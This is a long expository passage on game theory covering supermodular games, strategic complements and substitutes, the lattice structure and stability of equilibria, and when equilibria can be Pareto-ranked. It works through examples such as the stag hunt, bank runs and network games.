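The procedure can also be slow. Every round except the last moves at least one player by at least one step, so with k players who each have n possible actions, there may be almost n·k rounds. For two players with a million actions each, that is about two million rounds, while a binary search takes on the order of 400 evaluations of B. With many players there may be no fast method. Etessami, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria*, showed that finding an equilibrium of a supermodular game is computationally equivalent to finding a Tarski fixed point. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tarski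 Fixed Points in Quasi-FPT Queries*, then proved that the number of evaluations needed grows faster than any polynomial in k and the logarithm of n. That result covers only algorithms that evaluate B without inspecting how it works. Batziou, Hollender and colleagues (2026), in *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail*, proved that even algorithms that do inspect it cannot run in polynomial time if any of several standard kinds of cryptographic assumption holds.

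### Starting somewhere in the middle

Suppose both players in the game with g start at 0.6 and keep best-responding to each other. Their actions rise to 0.648, then 0.716, and approach 1. If they both start at 0.4, their actions fall to 0.352, then 0.284, and approach 0. The equilibrium at ½ is unstable because the best response has a slope of 1.5 there, so a small deviation grows by about half in every round. The equilibria at 0 and 1 are stable because the slope there is 0, so small deviations shrink toward zero.

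If the players start at different points, the order in which they move matters. Suppose player 1 starts at 0.6 and player 2 at 0.4. If they take turns and player 1 goes first, player 1 drops to 0.352, player 2 drops to 0.284 in response, and both end up at 0. If player 2 goes first, both end up at 1. If they always move at the same time, they go to (0.352, 0.648), then (0.716, 0.284), and eventually alternate between points close to (0, 1) and (1, 0). So repeated best responses aren't guaranteed to lead to an equilibrium, even when actions are complements.

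In other games, the starting point does limit where the players can go. *On sequences of iterations of increasing and continuous mappings on complete lattices* (Olszewski, 2021) considers two teammates who each choose an effort between 0 and 1. The team's output equals the lower of the two efforts, and each unit of a player's effort lowers that player's payoff by less than 1. The best response is to match the other player, so every pair of equal efforts is an equilibrium, and Theorem 5 again rules out nothing. But if the players start at 0.2 and 0.8 and respond simultaneously, they swap efforts forever, staying between 0.2 and 0.8. Olszewski finds the tightest such equilibrium bounds for any starting point when best responses are continuous.

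Mixed equilibria are unstable for a similar reason to the equilibrium at ½. In the mixed equilibrium of the stag hunt from the first section, each hunter hunts stag with probability 3/4. This makes the other hunter indifferent, since hunting stag gains 1 with probability 3/4 and loses 3 with probability 1/4. Suppose instead that each hunter believes the other will hunt stag with probability 0.76. Both then strictly prefer to hunt stag, and seeing the other do so makes each more confident that it will happen again, so their beliefs never return to 3/4.

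Echenique and Edlin (2004), in *Mixed equilibria are unstable in games of strategic complements*, prove this for every game with strict complements and every equilibrium in which at least two players randomise. They assume that players best-respond to their current beliefs without trying to influence later rounds, and that a player who sees actions at least as high as any that player thought possible doesn't then expect lower ones. Economists often defend mixed equilibria by supposing that each player has small private reasons to prefer one action or the other, so nobody needs to randomise deliberately. Echenique and Edlin show that the equilibrium is still unstable if those reasons are small compared with the initial error in beliefs.

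### How steep best responses have to be

Complements are necessary but not sufficient for a symmetric game with continuous best responses to have several symmetric equilibria. The quadratic game with c = 1/4 has complements and only one equilibrium. Cooper and John explain that a player's best response, as a function of the common action of everyone else, must also have a slope of at least 1 somewhere. Symmetric equilibria are the points where the best response equals the others' action, so its graph meets the 45-degree line at each of them and has an average slope of 1 between any two.

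Even a slope above 1 somewhere doesn't guarantee multiple equilibria. Suppose we add 0.1·x_i to each player's payoff in the game with g. The best response becomes g(x_j) + 0.1, capped at 1. Its slope at ½ is still 1.5, but the curve is above the 45-degree line everywhere below 1, so the only equilibrium is (1, 1).

A slope above 1 at an equilibrium is sufficient for other equilibria to exist. Just above that equilibrium, the best response is higher than the action it responds to. At the top of the range it can't be higher, because no higher action is available. So a continuous best-response curve must meet the 45-degree line again at some higher action and, by the same reasoning, at a lower one.

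In Cooper and John's model of joint effort, the slope is more likely to reach 1 if people's inputs strongly complement each other, the value of extra consumption falls slowly and the cost of effort rises slowly. They also discuss an extreme version by John Bryant, in which output depends only on the lowest effort. Each person then matches the others' effort one for one up to some limit, so the slope is 1 over that range and every common level of effort within it is an equilibrium.

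### Lattices and chains

In all the examples so far, the equilibria form a chain, meaning that of any two, one is above the other. But the equilibria of a supermodular game don't have to form a chain. Suppose a four-player game consists of two separate stag hunts, one between players 1 and 2 and the other between players 3 and 4. The equilibrium in which only players 1 and 2 hunt stag is neither above nor below the one in which only players 3 and 4 do.

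However, the equilibria always form a lattice, meaning that any two have a lowest equilibrium above both (their join) and a highest equilibrium below both (their meet). In the example, the join is the equilibrium in which all four hunt stag, and the meet is the one in which all four hunt hare. If best responses are unique, the equilibria are the fixed points of the best-response function, which form a complete lattice by Tarski's theorem. Zhou proved this for supermodular games in general in 1994, building on a result by Vives, and *Existence and structure of Nash equilibria for supermodular games* (2024) corrects some problems in Zhou's proof.

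Vives and Vravosinos note that a symmetric game has only symmetric equilibria if actions are one-dimensional and increasing differences are strict. The argument is the same as in the game with g. If one player chose a lower action than another, the lower player would face higher actions, since everyone else's actions are the same for both. With strict increasing differences, the lower player's best response would then be at least as high as the other's, which is a contradiction. A single number therefore describes each equilibrium, so the equilibria form a chain.

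Even without symmetry, any two equilibria are ordered, with every player acting at least as high in one as in the other, if actions are one-dimensional, complements are strict, and there are fewer than four players. Suppose instead that some players act higher in equilibrium A than in equilibrium B, and others act lower. If only one player acts higher in A, that player faces lower actions from the others there, and can't want to act higher. So at least two players must act higher in A, and by the same argument at least two others must act higher in B.

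Neary (2026), in *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games*, gives an example in which the players aren't in separate groups. Six players each choose a low or a high action, and want to match their neighbours in a network. Player 2 has three neighbours, which are players 3, 4 and 6. Player 4 is also linked to player 5, and player 6 to player 1. A match pays 0.6 if both choose low and 0.4 if both choose high, so a player prefers high if more than 60 per cent of their neighbours choose it. There are four equilibria:

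| Equilibrium | Players who choose high |
|---|---|
| Smallest | none |
| A | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 6 |
| Largest | all |

A and B are incomparable. To find the equilibrium just below them, Neary's method starts by giving each player the lower of their actions in A and B, so only players 2 and 3 choose high. This isn't an equilibrium, because only one of player 2's three neighbours chooses high. Players then switch to their best response, but only if it is lower than their current action. Player 2 switches to low, then player 3 does, and the process stops at the smallest equilibrium.

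The method works because nobody wants to move up. Any player who chooses low at the start also chooses low in A or in B, where the others act at least as high, so low is still best when the others act lower. When the downward moves stop, no one wants to move in either direction, so the players are at an equilibrium. The process can't drop below any equilibrium that lies below both A and B, so it stops at the highest of these. The join comes from taking the higher of each player's two actions and allowing only upward moves. In this example, everyone then starts at high, which is already an equilibrium.

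Neary uses the same one-directional moves to work out which equilibria are reachable from a given starting point when players revise one at a time. Allowing only downward moves until they stop, and then only upward moves, leads to the lowest reachable equilibrium. The opposite order leads to the highest. Suppose that players 2, 4, 5 and 6 start at high and players 1 and 3 at low. Both the smallest and the largest equilibrium are then reachable, but the next move can change this. If player 1 moves next, they switch to high to match player 6, and only the largest equilibrium remains reachable. If player 6 moves next instead, they switch to low, because only one of their two neighbours chooses high, and the players can no longer reach any equilibrium above A. Neary proves that the range between the lowest and highest reachable equilibria never widens as players best-respond.

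### What happens when payoffs change

If a change raises the return to acting higher for some players and lowers it for none, the largest and smallest equilibria can't fall (Milgrom and Roberts's Theorem 6). This follows from Tarski's construction. No player's best response falls, so every combination x that was below B(x) still is. The collection of these combinations can only grow, so its least upper bound, the largest equilibrium, can't fall.

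For example, take the quadratic game with c = 1/2, in which both players choose 2 in equilibrium, and raise t_1 from 1 to 1.3. Player 1 goes up to 2.3. Player 2's payoff function hasn't changed, but they respond to player 1's move by going up to 2.15. Player 1 then goes up to 2.375, player 2 to 2.1875, and their actions converge to (2.4, 2.2).

Player 1's initial response of 0.3 has led to a total rise of 0.6. Cooper and John call this a multiplier. They show that when a change directly affects only one player, the total response is 1/(1 − ρ) times that player's initial response, where ρ is the slope of the best response when all the others move together. Here ρ is 1/2, so the multiplier is 2. With ρ = 0.9 it would be 10. They say there is a multiplier effect when the total response is larger than the affected player's own final response, which in turn is larger than that player's initial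 response. Near a stable equilibrium, this happens exactly when actions are complements. If c were −1/2, player 1 would end up 0.4 higher and player 2 0.2 lower, so the total would rise by only 0.2.

The formula applies to small changes around one equilibrium. When there are several equilibria, a change in payoffs can also make some of them disappear. Suppose that we add τ·x_i to each player's payoff in the game with g. The equilibrium actions are:

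| τ | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.061 | 0.395 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | none | 1 |

The smallest equilibrium rises with τ and the largest stays where it is, as Theorem 6 requires. The theorem doesn't cover the middle equilibrium, which falls from 0.5 to 0.395 even though each player's return to acting higher has gone up. Players who start at ½ when τ rises to 0.05 would still move up. Their best responses are 0.55, then about 0.62, and so on up to 1. Vives and Vravosinos cite a more general result from Echenique (2002). In a game with complements, an equilibrium that varies continuously with a parameter like τ but doesn't rise with it is unstable.

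When τ reaches 0.1, the lower two equilibria have disappeared, and players who start at 0 move up to 1. If τ then goes back to 0, they stay at 1, because (1, 1) is still an equilibrium. A temporary change in payoffs can therefore shift the players permanently from the smallest equilibrium to the largest.

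## When can the equilibria of a game with complements be Pareto-ranked?

A temporary change in payoffs can permanently move players from the smallest equilibrium to the largest, but complements alone don't determine whether they gain from the move. In the quadratic game, the term e·x_j changed the players' payoffs but not their best responses. The same is true of any term that depends only on the others' actions, because adding it to a player's payoff doesn't change what that player gains by switching between their own actions. The cross-partials, best responses and equilibria therefore stay the same, but that player may prefer a different equilibrium.

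Take the stag hunt from the first section, with stag as the higher action. Two stag hunters get 4 each, two hare hunters get 3 each, and a lone stag hunter gets 0 while the other hunter gets 3. Now suppose that stag hunters trample their neighbour's vegetables, which costs the neighbour 2. A hunter whose neighbour hunts stag gets 2 from hunting stag and 1 from hunting hare, where before it was 4 and 3. The gain from hunting stag is 1 in both cases, so the equilibria are the same, but their ranking is reversed. If only hunter 2 grows vegetables, there is no ranking at all:

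| Who loses 2 when the other hunts stag | Both hunt hare | Both hunt stag | Better equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | stag, for both |
| Both hunters | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | hare, for both |
| Hunter 2 only | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | stag for hunter 1, hare for hunter 2 |

If best responses are unique, we can produce any ranking of the equilibria by adding to each player's payoff a term that depends only on the others' actions. A player never faces the same actions by the others in two different equilibria, because the player would respond the same way in both and the equilibria would be identical. We can therefore add a different amount at each equilibrium and give every player whatever payoff we like there.

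Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, call two games strategically equivalent if they differ only by such terms. They credit Morris and Ui (2004) with the result that these games have the same best responses and Nash equilibria. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) calls the added terms the nonstrategic component of a game and shows how much they affect efficiency. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome Pareto-dominates it. For any finite game that has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, we can choose the added terms so that the Pareto-optimal outcomes are exactly the equilibria of this kind. In the stag hunt, subtracting 4 from a hunter's payoff when the other hunts stag and 3 when the other hunts hare achieves this. Each hunter then gets 0 in both equilibria. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets −3 and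 the other gets −1.

Added terms can also make an equilibrium compare badly with other outcomes. In maximin play, each player picks the strategy with the best worst case. For any equilibrium of a finite two-player game, Hargreaves Heap and Seven construct a strategically equivalent game in which the equilibrium payoffs are unchanged, but maximin play gives both players at least as much.

### Milgrom and Roberts's welfare theorem

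To rank equilibria we therefore need an assumption about spillovers, such as the one in Milgrom and Roberts's Theorem 7. Suppose a supermodular game has two equilibria, y and z, with every player's action at least as high in y as in z. Let u_i(a, y) be player i's payoff from action a when the others act as they do in y.

- If player i's payoff from their lowest action never falls when the others act higher, player i gets at least as much in y as in z.
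- If player i's payoff from their highest action never rises when the others act higher, player i gets at most as much in y as in z.

If every player meets the condition at the lowest action, the largest equilibrium is the best for everyone and the smallest is the worst. If every player meets the condition at the highest action, the smallest equilibrium is the best for everyone and the largest is the worst.

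Milgrom and Roberts call the proof "obvious" and leave it out. It has two steps. Let ℓ be player i's lowest action and a any other. By increasing differences, the gain from moving up from ℓ to a is at least as large when the others act as in y:

u_i(a, y) − u_i(ℓ, y) ≥ u_i(a, z) − u_i(ℓ, z)

Rearranging gives

u_i(a, y) − u_i(a, z) ≥ u_i(ℓ, y) − u_i(ℓ, z)

The right-hand side is at least zero by assumption, so the left-hand side is too. The condition therefore holds for every action as well as the lowest one, which means that whatever player i does, they are at least as well off when the others act as in y.

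The second step compares the equilibria. Let y_i and z_i be player i's actions in them. Then

u_i(y_i, y) ≥ u_i(z_i, y) ≥ u_i(z_i, z)

The first inequality holds because y_i is a best response to the others' actions in y, and we have just shown the second. For the condition at the highest action, the same steps work with the inequalities reversed.

For smooth payoffs, as the first section showed, the cross-partial is the rate at which the spillover changes as your own action rises. With complements this rate is nonnegative, so if the spillover is nonnegative at your lowest action, it is also nonnegative at every higher one. In the quadratic game the spillover is c·x_i + e and the lowest action is 0, so if c is positive we only have to check that e is nonnegative.

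The condition is often easy to check because the lowest action amounts to opting out. A hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other hunter does. Someone who doesn't search for trading partners gains nothing when others search harder, and a firm that charges exactly its unit cost makes no profit whatever its rivals charge. These payoffs are constant, so they never fall. Milgrom and Roberts say that nearly all the applications they cite meet the theorem's conditions. In price competition, for example, all the firms prefer the equilibrium with the highest prices. Their customers presumably don't, but the Pareto ranking covers only the players, which here are the firms.

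The first step needs increasing differences, and single crossing isn't enough. Suppose players 2 and 3 play a stag hunt with each other, and player 1's payoff depends on what they do. When players 2 and 3 both switch from hare to stag, player 1's payoff from the lower action rises from 0 to 1, and the payoff from the higher action falls from 5 to 2. The higher action is better in both cases, so single crossing holds and player 1 always takes the higher action, getting 5 in the smaller equilibrium but only 2 in the larger.

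Theorem 7 shows only that a player gets at least as much in y as in z. Player i gets strictly more in y if y_i is a better response to the others' actions in y than z_i is, or if the others' higher actions strictly benefit a player who chooses z_i. In the stag hunt, the other player's action makes no difference to a hare hunter, but each hunter strictly prefers stag when the other hunts stag, so the equilibrium in which both hunt stag strongly Pareto-dominates the one in which both hunt hare.

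The proof doesn't require z to be an equilibrium. So if the condition at the lowest action holds for everyone, an equilibrium is at least as good for every player as any outcome in which nobody takes a higher action. All rationalizable strategies lie at or below the largest equilibrium, so players who use them can't do better than they would in that equilibrium. The smallest equilibrium is the worst equilibrium, but not necessarily the worst outcome. In the stag hunt, the smallest equilibrium is for both players to hunt hare, which gives them 3 each, but a player who hunts stag alone gets 0.

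Economists and computer scientists still use the theorem in this form. *Content Creation with Spillovers* (2026) uses the same two-step argument to show that the largest equilibrium Pareto-dominates every other equilibrium in a game between creators whose actions benefit one another.

### Symmetric equilibria

In a symmetric equilibrium of a symmetric game, every player gets the same payoff. Any two such equilibria with different payoffs are therefore Pareto-ranked, whatever the spillovers. The spillovers determine which one is better.

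Cooper and John show this differently, using derivatives. Let V(a, x) be a player's payoff from action a when everyone else chooses x, and let b(x) be the best response to x. If x rises a little and the player keeps best-responding, their payoff V(b(x), x) changes because others act differently, which is the spillover, and because the player adjusts their own action. But the marginal payoff from one's own action is zero at a best response, so the adjustment has no effect on the payoff to a first approximation (the envelope theorem). The payoff along the best-response curve therefore changes at a rate equal to the spillover. Symmetric equilibria all lie on this curve, so if spillovers are positive, an equilibrium with a higher action gives every player a higher payoff.

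In the game with g from the previous section, player i's payoff is x_i·g(x_j) − x_i²/2, and the best response to the other player's choice x is g(x). This best response gives a payoff of g(x)²/2, which rises with x. At the three equilibria, where both players choose 0, ½ or 1, the payoffs are 0, 1/8 and 1/2.

If we add e·x_j to each player's payoff, the equilibria stay at 0, ½ and 1, but the payoff at a symmetric equilibrium x becomes x²/2 + e·x:

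| e | Both choose 0 | Both choose ½ | Both choose 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| −0.4 | 0 | −0.075 | 0.1 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.375 | −0.5 |
| −1.5 | 0 | −0.625 | −1 |

The spillover is now x_i·g′(x_j) + e, where g′ is between 0 and 1.5. When e = 0 it is never negative, and when e = −1.5 it is never positive, so Theorem 7 covers both cases. For values of e in between, the spillover is negative for some combinations of actions and positive for others. With e = −0.4, the largest equilibrium is the best and the middle one is the worst, so payoffs neither consistently rise nor consistently fall as the equilibrium actions increase. With e = −1, the smallest equilibrium is the best and the largest is the worst, even though Theorem 7's conditions don't hold.

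### Economies stuck at a low level of activity

Cooper and John call it a coordination failure when an economy settles in one equilibrium although everyone would be better off in another. The economy stays there because nobody gains by changing their action alone.

One of their examples is a simplified version of Peter Diamond's search model. Each person can produce one unit of a good, at a cost that varies from person to person, and can consume only by swapping it with someone who has also produced. Consuming is worth 1. Each person chooses a cutoff before learning their cost, and produces if the cost is below the cutoff. Each producer meets one other person at random, so the chance of a trade is the share of people who produce. If everyone else's cutoff is x, that share is G(x), the probability that a cost is below x. Producing is worthwhile when the cost is below the chance of a trade,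 so the best cutoff is G(x).

If costs lie between 0 and 1 and cluster around the middle, G can be the same function as g. The equilibrium cutoffs are then 0, ½ and 1, as before. At a cutoff of 0, nobody produces because there is nobody to trade with, and everyone gets 0. At ½, half the people produce and the expected payoff is 3/32. At 1, everyone produces and the expected payoff is 1/2. If costs are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, G(x) = x and every cutoff is an equilibrium. The expected payoff is x²/2, so welfare rises with the amount of trade.

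Bryant's lowest-effort model from the previous section also has a continuum of equilibria. Theorem 7 applies to it because someone who makes no effort gets no output whatever the others do. The envelope argument doesn't apply directly because payoffs have a kink where efforts are equal. For example, if two teammates each get the lower of their two efforts minus 0.4 times their own effort, a common effort of x gives each of them 0.6x.

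Cooper and John also describe an economy in which the people in each sector spend their income on the goods of other sectors. When one sector produces more, its workers and owners buy more from the others, which then have a reason to expand too. If every sector expanded at once, everyone might gain, but a firm that expands alone takes the demand for its product as given and may only push down its own price. Cooper and John note that this problem requires imperfect competition or prices that don't adjust, since it can't happen if firms can sell as much as they want at the going price.

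### When higher actions hurt the others

If everyone's spillovers are negative, the smallest equilibrium is the best. Diamond and Dybvig's bank is an example, with withdrawing as the higher action. Suppose a quarter of depositors need their money early and withdraw whatever happens. With the numbers from the first section, they get 1.2 for each unit deposited if nobody else withdraws, and those who wait get about 1.87. If everyone tries to withdraw, the bank can pay 1.2 to five sixths of them and nothing to the rest, so the average payment is 1. Depositors are also risk-averse, so the uncertainty about who gets paid makes a run even worse for them. All of them prefer the equilibrium without a run.

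Theorem 7 doesn't apply to this game because, as Goldstein and Pauzner point out, withdrawals stop being complements once the bank fails. But we can still use the second step of the proof. There we need complements only to extend the spillover condition from one extreme action to the others, and here the condition holds for both actions, since more withdrawals never help a depositor, whether they wait or withdraw. Without a run, a patient depositor who waits gets at least what they would get by withdrawing, and withdrawing then pays at least as much as it does during a run.

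Arms races are similar. In Milgrom and Roberts's simplest version, a country with x_i arms gets B(x_i − x_j) − C(x_i), where C is the cost of arms and B is the concave benefit of having more than the other country. Suppose that B is also increasing, so that each country's arms hurt the other. In a symmetric equilibrium, the marginal cost C′(x) equals B′(0). If the marginal cost rises and falls as the stock of arms grows, several values of x can satisfy this condition. The countries are equally armed in all of these equilibria, so each gets B(0) − C(x), and both prefer the one where arms cost least.

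### When the players' interests conflict

Theorem 7 also covers games in which some players have positive spillovers at their lowest action and the rest have negative spillovers at their highest action. The largest equilibrium is then best for the first group and worst for the second, and the reverse holds for the smallest equilibrium.

Milgrom and Roberts give the adoption of a new technology as an example. Users whom the old technology serves badly prefer the equilibrium in which the most people adopt the new one, and users whom it serves well like that equilibrium least. Suppose that two firms can each use an old or a new file format, and that they can only exchange files if they use the same one. Firm 1 gains nothing from exchanging files in the old format, and firm 2 gains nothing from exchanging them in the new one. The payoffs are:

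| | Firm 2 uses old | Firm 2 uses new |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 uses old** | 1, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Firm 1 uses new** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

Each firm's gain from using the new format rises by 3 if the other uses it too, so the actions are complements. Firm 1 gets 1 from the old format whatever firm 2 does, and firm 2 gets 1 from the new format whatever firm 1 does, so the theorem applies. The firms are in equilibrium if both use the old format or both use the new one. Firm 1 prefers the new-format equilibrium, where it gets 3 instead of 1, and firm 2 prefers the old-format equilibrium, where it gets 3 instead of 1.

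Even a game that treats both players alike can have this kind of conflict. In the battle of the sexes, a couple want to spend the evening together, but Ann prefers the opera and Bob prefers a boxing match. Each gets 2 if they go together to the event that player prefers, 1 if they go together to the other event, and 0 if they go to different events. Let the opera be the higher action. Ann's gain from choosing it is −1 if Bob goes to the boxing and 2 if he goes to the opera, and Bob's gain is −2 if Ann goes to the boxing and 1 if she goes to the opera. Each player's gain is larger when the other chooses the opera, so the actions are complements, and the equilibrium at the opera is higher than the one at the boxing. But Ann is better off at the opera and Bob is better off at the boxing, so the equilibria aren't Pareto-ranked.

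Neither of the theorem's conditions holds here. When Bob moves from the boxing to the opera, Ann loses 1 if she is at the boxing and gains 2 if she is at the opera. So her payoff from the lowest action falls and her payoff from the highest action rises, and the same is true of Bob when Ann moves. The file-format game is the battle of the sexes with an extra 1 for Ann whenever Bob goes to the opera and an extra 1 for Bob whenever Ann goes to the boxing. These additions don't change anyone's behaviour, but they make the theorem apply.

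The conditions can also fail when the equilibria are ranked. In a game Neary uses, two players get 0.6 each if both choose low, 0.4 each if both choose high, and 0 if their choices differ. When one player switches from low to high, the other loses 0.6 if they chose low and gains 0.4 if they chose high. The battle of the sexes has the same pattern, but in Neary's game both players prefer the equilibrium in which they choose low.

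### Equilibria that neither lies above the other

Theorem 7 only compares two equilibria when every player's action is at least as high in one as in the other. If spillovers are positive but some equilibria aren't comparable in this way, the theorem only guarantees that the largest equilibrium is the best and the smallest is the worst. Vives and Vravosinos say more generally that equilibria can be Pareto-ranked when spillovers are positive.

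In the previous section's game with two separate stag hunts, all four players get 4 if everyone hunts stag and 3 if everyone hunts hare. If only players 1 and 2 hunt stag, the payoffs are (4, 4, 3, 3), and if only players 3 and 4 do, they are (3, 3, 4, 4). Both of these equilibria are worse than the largest and better than the smallest, but neither Pareto-dominates the other.

Neary's six-player network from the previous section has both problems, since it has incomparable equilibria and the spillover changes sign. Each player plays the game with payoffs of 0.6 and 0.4 with each of their neighbours. In equilibrium A, players 2, 3, 4 and 5 choose high, and in equilibrium B, players 1, 2, 3 and 6 do. Adding up what each player gets from all their neighbours gives:

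| Equilibrium | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | Player 5 | Player 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest (all low) | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Largest (all high) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The smallest equilibrium Pareto-dominates the other three, because in it everyone matches all their neighbours on the action that pays more. A and B aren't Pareto-ranked, because players 1 and 4 prefer A and players 5 and 6 prefer B. The largest equilibrium isn't Pareto-ranked with either A or B. Player 1 prefers A to the largest equilibrium, because in A they match their only neighbour on low, and player 5 prefers B to it for the same reason.

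Suppose each player gets an extra 0.6 for every neighbour who chooses high. Choosing low then gives a payoff of 0.6 per neighbour whatever the neighbours do, so the condition at the lowest action holds. The equilibria do not change, but the largest now Pareto-dominates all the others and the smallest is the worst. A and B are still unranked, because players 4 and 5 prefer A and players 1 and 6 prefer B.

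### The best equilibrium can still be inefficient

An equilibrium that is better for everyone than any other equilibrium may still be worse for everyone than some outcome that isn't an equilibrium. In the quadratic game with c = 1/4 and e = 0, each player gets about 0.889 at the equilibrium but would get 1 if both chose 2. If both raise their action by 0.1 from the equilibrium, each player's own increase has almost no effect on their payoff, because the marginal payoff is zero at a best response. But the spillover at the equilibrium is 1/3 per unit of the other's action, so each gains about 0.03, for a payoff of about 0.920.

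Milgrom and Roberts note that the same is true of the largest equilibrium in any smooth supermodular game with positive spillovers, as long as that equilibrium is below the players' highest possible actions. Everyone would gain from a small joint increase in actions. Any outcome that Pareto-dominates the largest equilibrium must have at least one player choosing a higher action, because the equilibrium is at least as good for everyone as any outcome in which nobody chooses a higher action.

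*Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (2026) studies agents who collect and exchange data. It uses positive spillovers to show that every agent weakly prefers the largest equilibrium to any other, and describes this property as stronger than Pareto optimality. That is true among equilibria, but the quadratic game shows that a Pareto-best equilibrium needn't be Pareto-optimal among all outcomes.

In some games the best equilibrium is efficient. In the stag hunt, both players already choose their highest action there. In Cooper and John's version of the search model, with costs distributed as in g, the spillover falls to zero when everyone produces. Almost nobody has a cost close to 1, so a slightly higher cutoff adds almost no trading partners. In Bryant's model, people who match one another's effort get what they jointly produce, so the highest equilibrium effort is also the common effort they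 like best. At the lower equilibria, everyone would gain from a joint increase, but anyone who worked harder alone would produce nothing extra.

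## How are the equilibria arranged when actions are substitutes?

When actions are substitutes, each player's best response falls as the others' actions rise, so Tarski's theorem no longer guarantees an equilibrium. Some of these games have no pure equilibrium (one in which nobody randomises). With only two players, reversing the order of one player's actions turns substitutes into complements, so the results for complements apply to the reordered game.

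### Reversing the order of one player's actions

Take the game with g(x) = 3x² − 2x³ and replace g(x_j) with 1 − g(x_j):

u_i = x_i·(1 − g(x_j)) − x_i²/2

Player i's best response is now 1 − g(x_j), which falls from 1 to 0 as x_j rises from 0 to 1. It also equals g(1 − x_j), because g is symmetric around its midpoint.

Let z = 1 − x_2 be the amount by which player 2's action falls short of the maximum. Player 1's best response is then g(z). Player 2's best response is x_2 = 1 − g(x_1), so z = g(x_1). These are the best responses of the game with complements, so the equilibrium values of (x_1, z) are (0, 0), (½, ½) and (1, 1). In the original actions (x_1, x_2), the equilibria are (0, 1), (½, ½) and (1, 0).

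Any two-player game with substitutes becomes a game with complements if we reverse the order of player 2's actions, so that z rises as x_2 falls. Player 1's return to a higher action falls with x_2, so it rises with z. Player 2's return to raising x_2 falls when player 1 takes a higher action, so the return to raising z rises. Vives and Vravosinos credit this trick to a 1990 paper by Vives and say that it typically comes up when two firms compete in output. It also works for chicken if the higher action is going straight for the first driver and swerving for the second. Each driver's gain from the higher action then goes from −1 to 1 when the other driver switches to the higher action.

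So every two-player game with substitutes has an equilibrium, given the same mild conditions as before. In the largest equilibrium under the new order, player 1 takes their highest equilibrium action and player 2 takes their lowest. The results about starting points also carry over. If the players in the game above start at (0.6, 0.4) and keep best-responding, they move towards (1, 0). If both start at 0.6 and always move at the same time, they eventually alternate between points close to (0, 0) and (1, 1).

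### Why the trick can fail with three players

The effect of player j's action on player i's incentives changes sign if we reverse the order of one player's actions, and changes back if we reverse both. To turn substitutes into complements, we have to reverse exactly one player in every pair who affect each other. This is impossible if three players all affect one another, because at least two of them will be either both reversed or both left unchanged. For example, reversing only player 2 leaves players 1 and 3 as substitutes.

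Suppose we link two players if either affects the other's incentives. Neary shows that a relabelling can turn a game with substitutes into one with complements exactly when the resulting network is bipartite, meaning that we can split the players into two groups with links only between the groups. The relabelling reverses the order of actions for everyone in one group. A network is bipartite exactly when it has no odd cycle. In a bipartite network, each step along a link switches groups, so a walk can return to its starting point only after an even number of steps.

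For example, suppose four households live in a row, and each can buy a ladder or borrow one from next door. A household wants to buy if neither neighbour has a ladder, and otherwise prefers to borrow. Houses 1 and 3 form one group and houses 2 and 4 the other. If we reverse the order for houses 2 and 4, so that not buying is their higher action, the game has complements. Its equilibria are:

| Households that buy | Place in the new order |
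|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | smallest |
| 1 and 4 | in between |
| 1 and 3 | largest |

Relabelling renames the equilibria without changing how many there are. Neary suggests that existing methods for finding all the equilibria in games with complements might therefore also work for substitutes on bipartite networks. The players can also have more than two actions, as long as each player's actions have a single order from lowest to highest.

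### A game with no pure equilibrium

Neary also proves that bipartite networks are the only ones on which every two-action game with substitutes has a pure equilibrium. On any network with an odd cycle, some choice of payoffs gives a game with no pure equilibrium.

Suppose three cafés stand around a square and each decides whether to open on Sundays. Most shoppers walk round the square in the same direction, so a café loses more customers to the café before it than to the one after it. Its gain from opening is 150 if both others are closed. This falls by 200 if the café before it opens and by 100 if the one after it does:

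| Café before | Café after | Gain from opening |
|---|---|---|
| closed | closed | 150 |
| closed | open | 50 |
| open | closed | −50 |
| open | open | −150 |

Each café wants to open exactly when the café before it is closed. If café 1 opens, café 2 stays closed, so café 3 opens, and then café 1 wants to close. If café 1 is closed, café 2 opens, café 3 stays closed, and café 1 wants to open. So there is no pure equilibrium, but there is a mixed one where each café opens with probability ½. Neary uses the same payoff pattern for longer odd cycles and gives everyone outside the cycle a reason to always choose the lower action.

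The example depends on one neighbour mattering more than the other. Suppose instead that each open rival reduces a café's gain by 160. The gain is then 150 with no open rivals and −10 with one, so there are three equilibria, each with exactly one café open.

More generally, Pei, Cao and Zhang (2026), in *Equilibria in heterogeneous multi-strategy network games*, show that if every player wants to differ from as many neighbours as possible, there is a pure equilibrium on any network, odd cycles included. They count the links whose two ends choose different actions. This number goes up whenever a player gains by switching, and it can't go up forever, so eventually nobody gains by switching. The result still holds if some players are committed to a fixed action. Vanelli, Arditti and colleagues (2025), in *On Signed Network Games with Binary Actions*, use a similar argument for two-action games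 in which some links matter more than others, provided each link matters equally to the players at both ends.

Odd cycles can also prevent a pure equilibrium when influence runs only one way. *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks with Constraints on Sharing* (2025) shows that a pure equilibrium in contributions exists if the network is bipartite, or if it has no odd cycles and nobody has more than one outgoing link.

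### No two equilibria are comparable

In the game with g, the café game with equal influence and the ladder game, no equilibrium has every player choosing an action at least as high as in another equilibrium. Roy and Sabarwal (2007), in *On the (non-)lattice structure of the equilibrium set*, prove this for games with substitutes in general.

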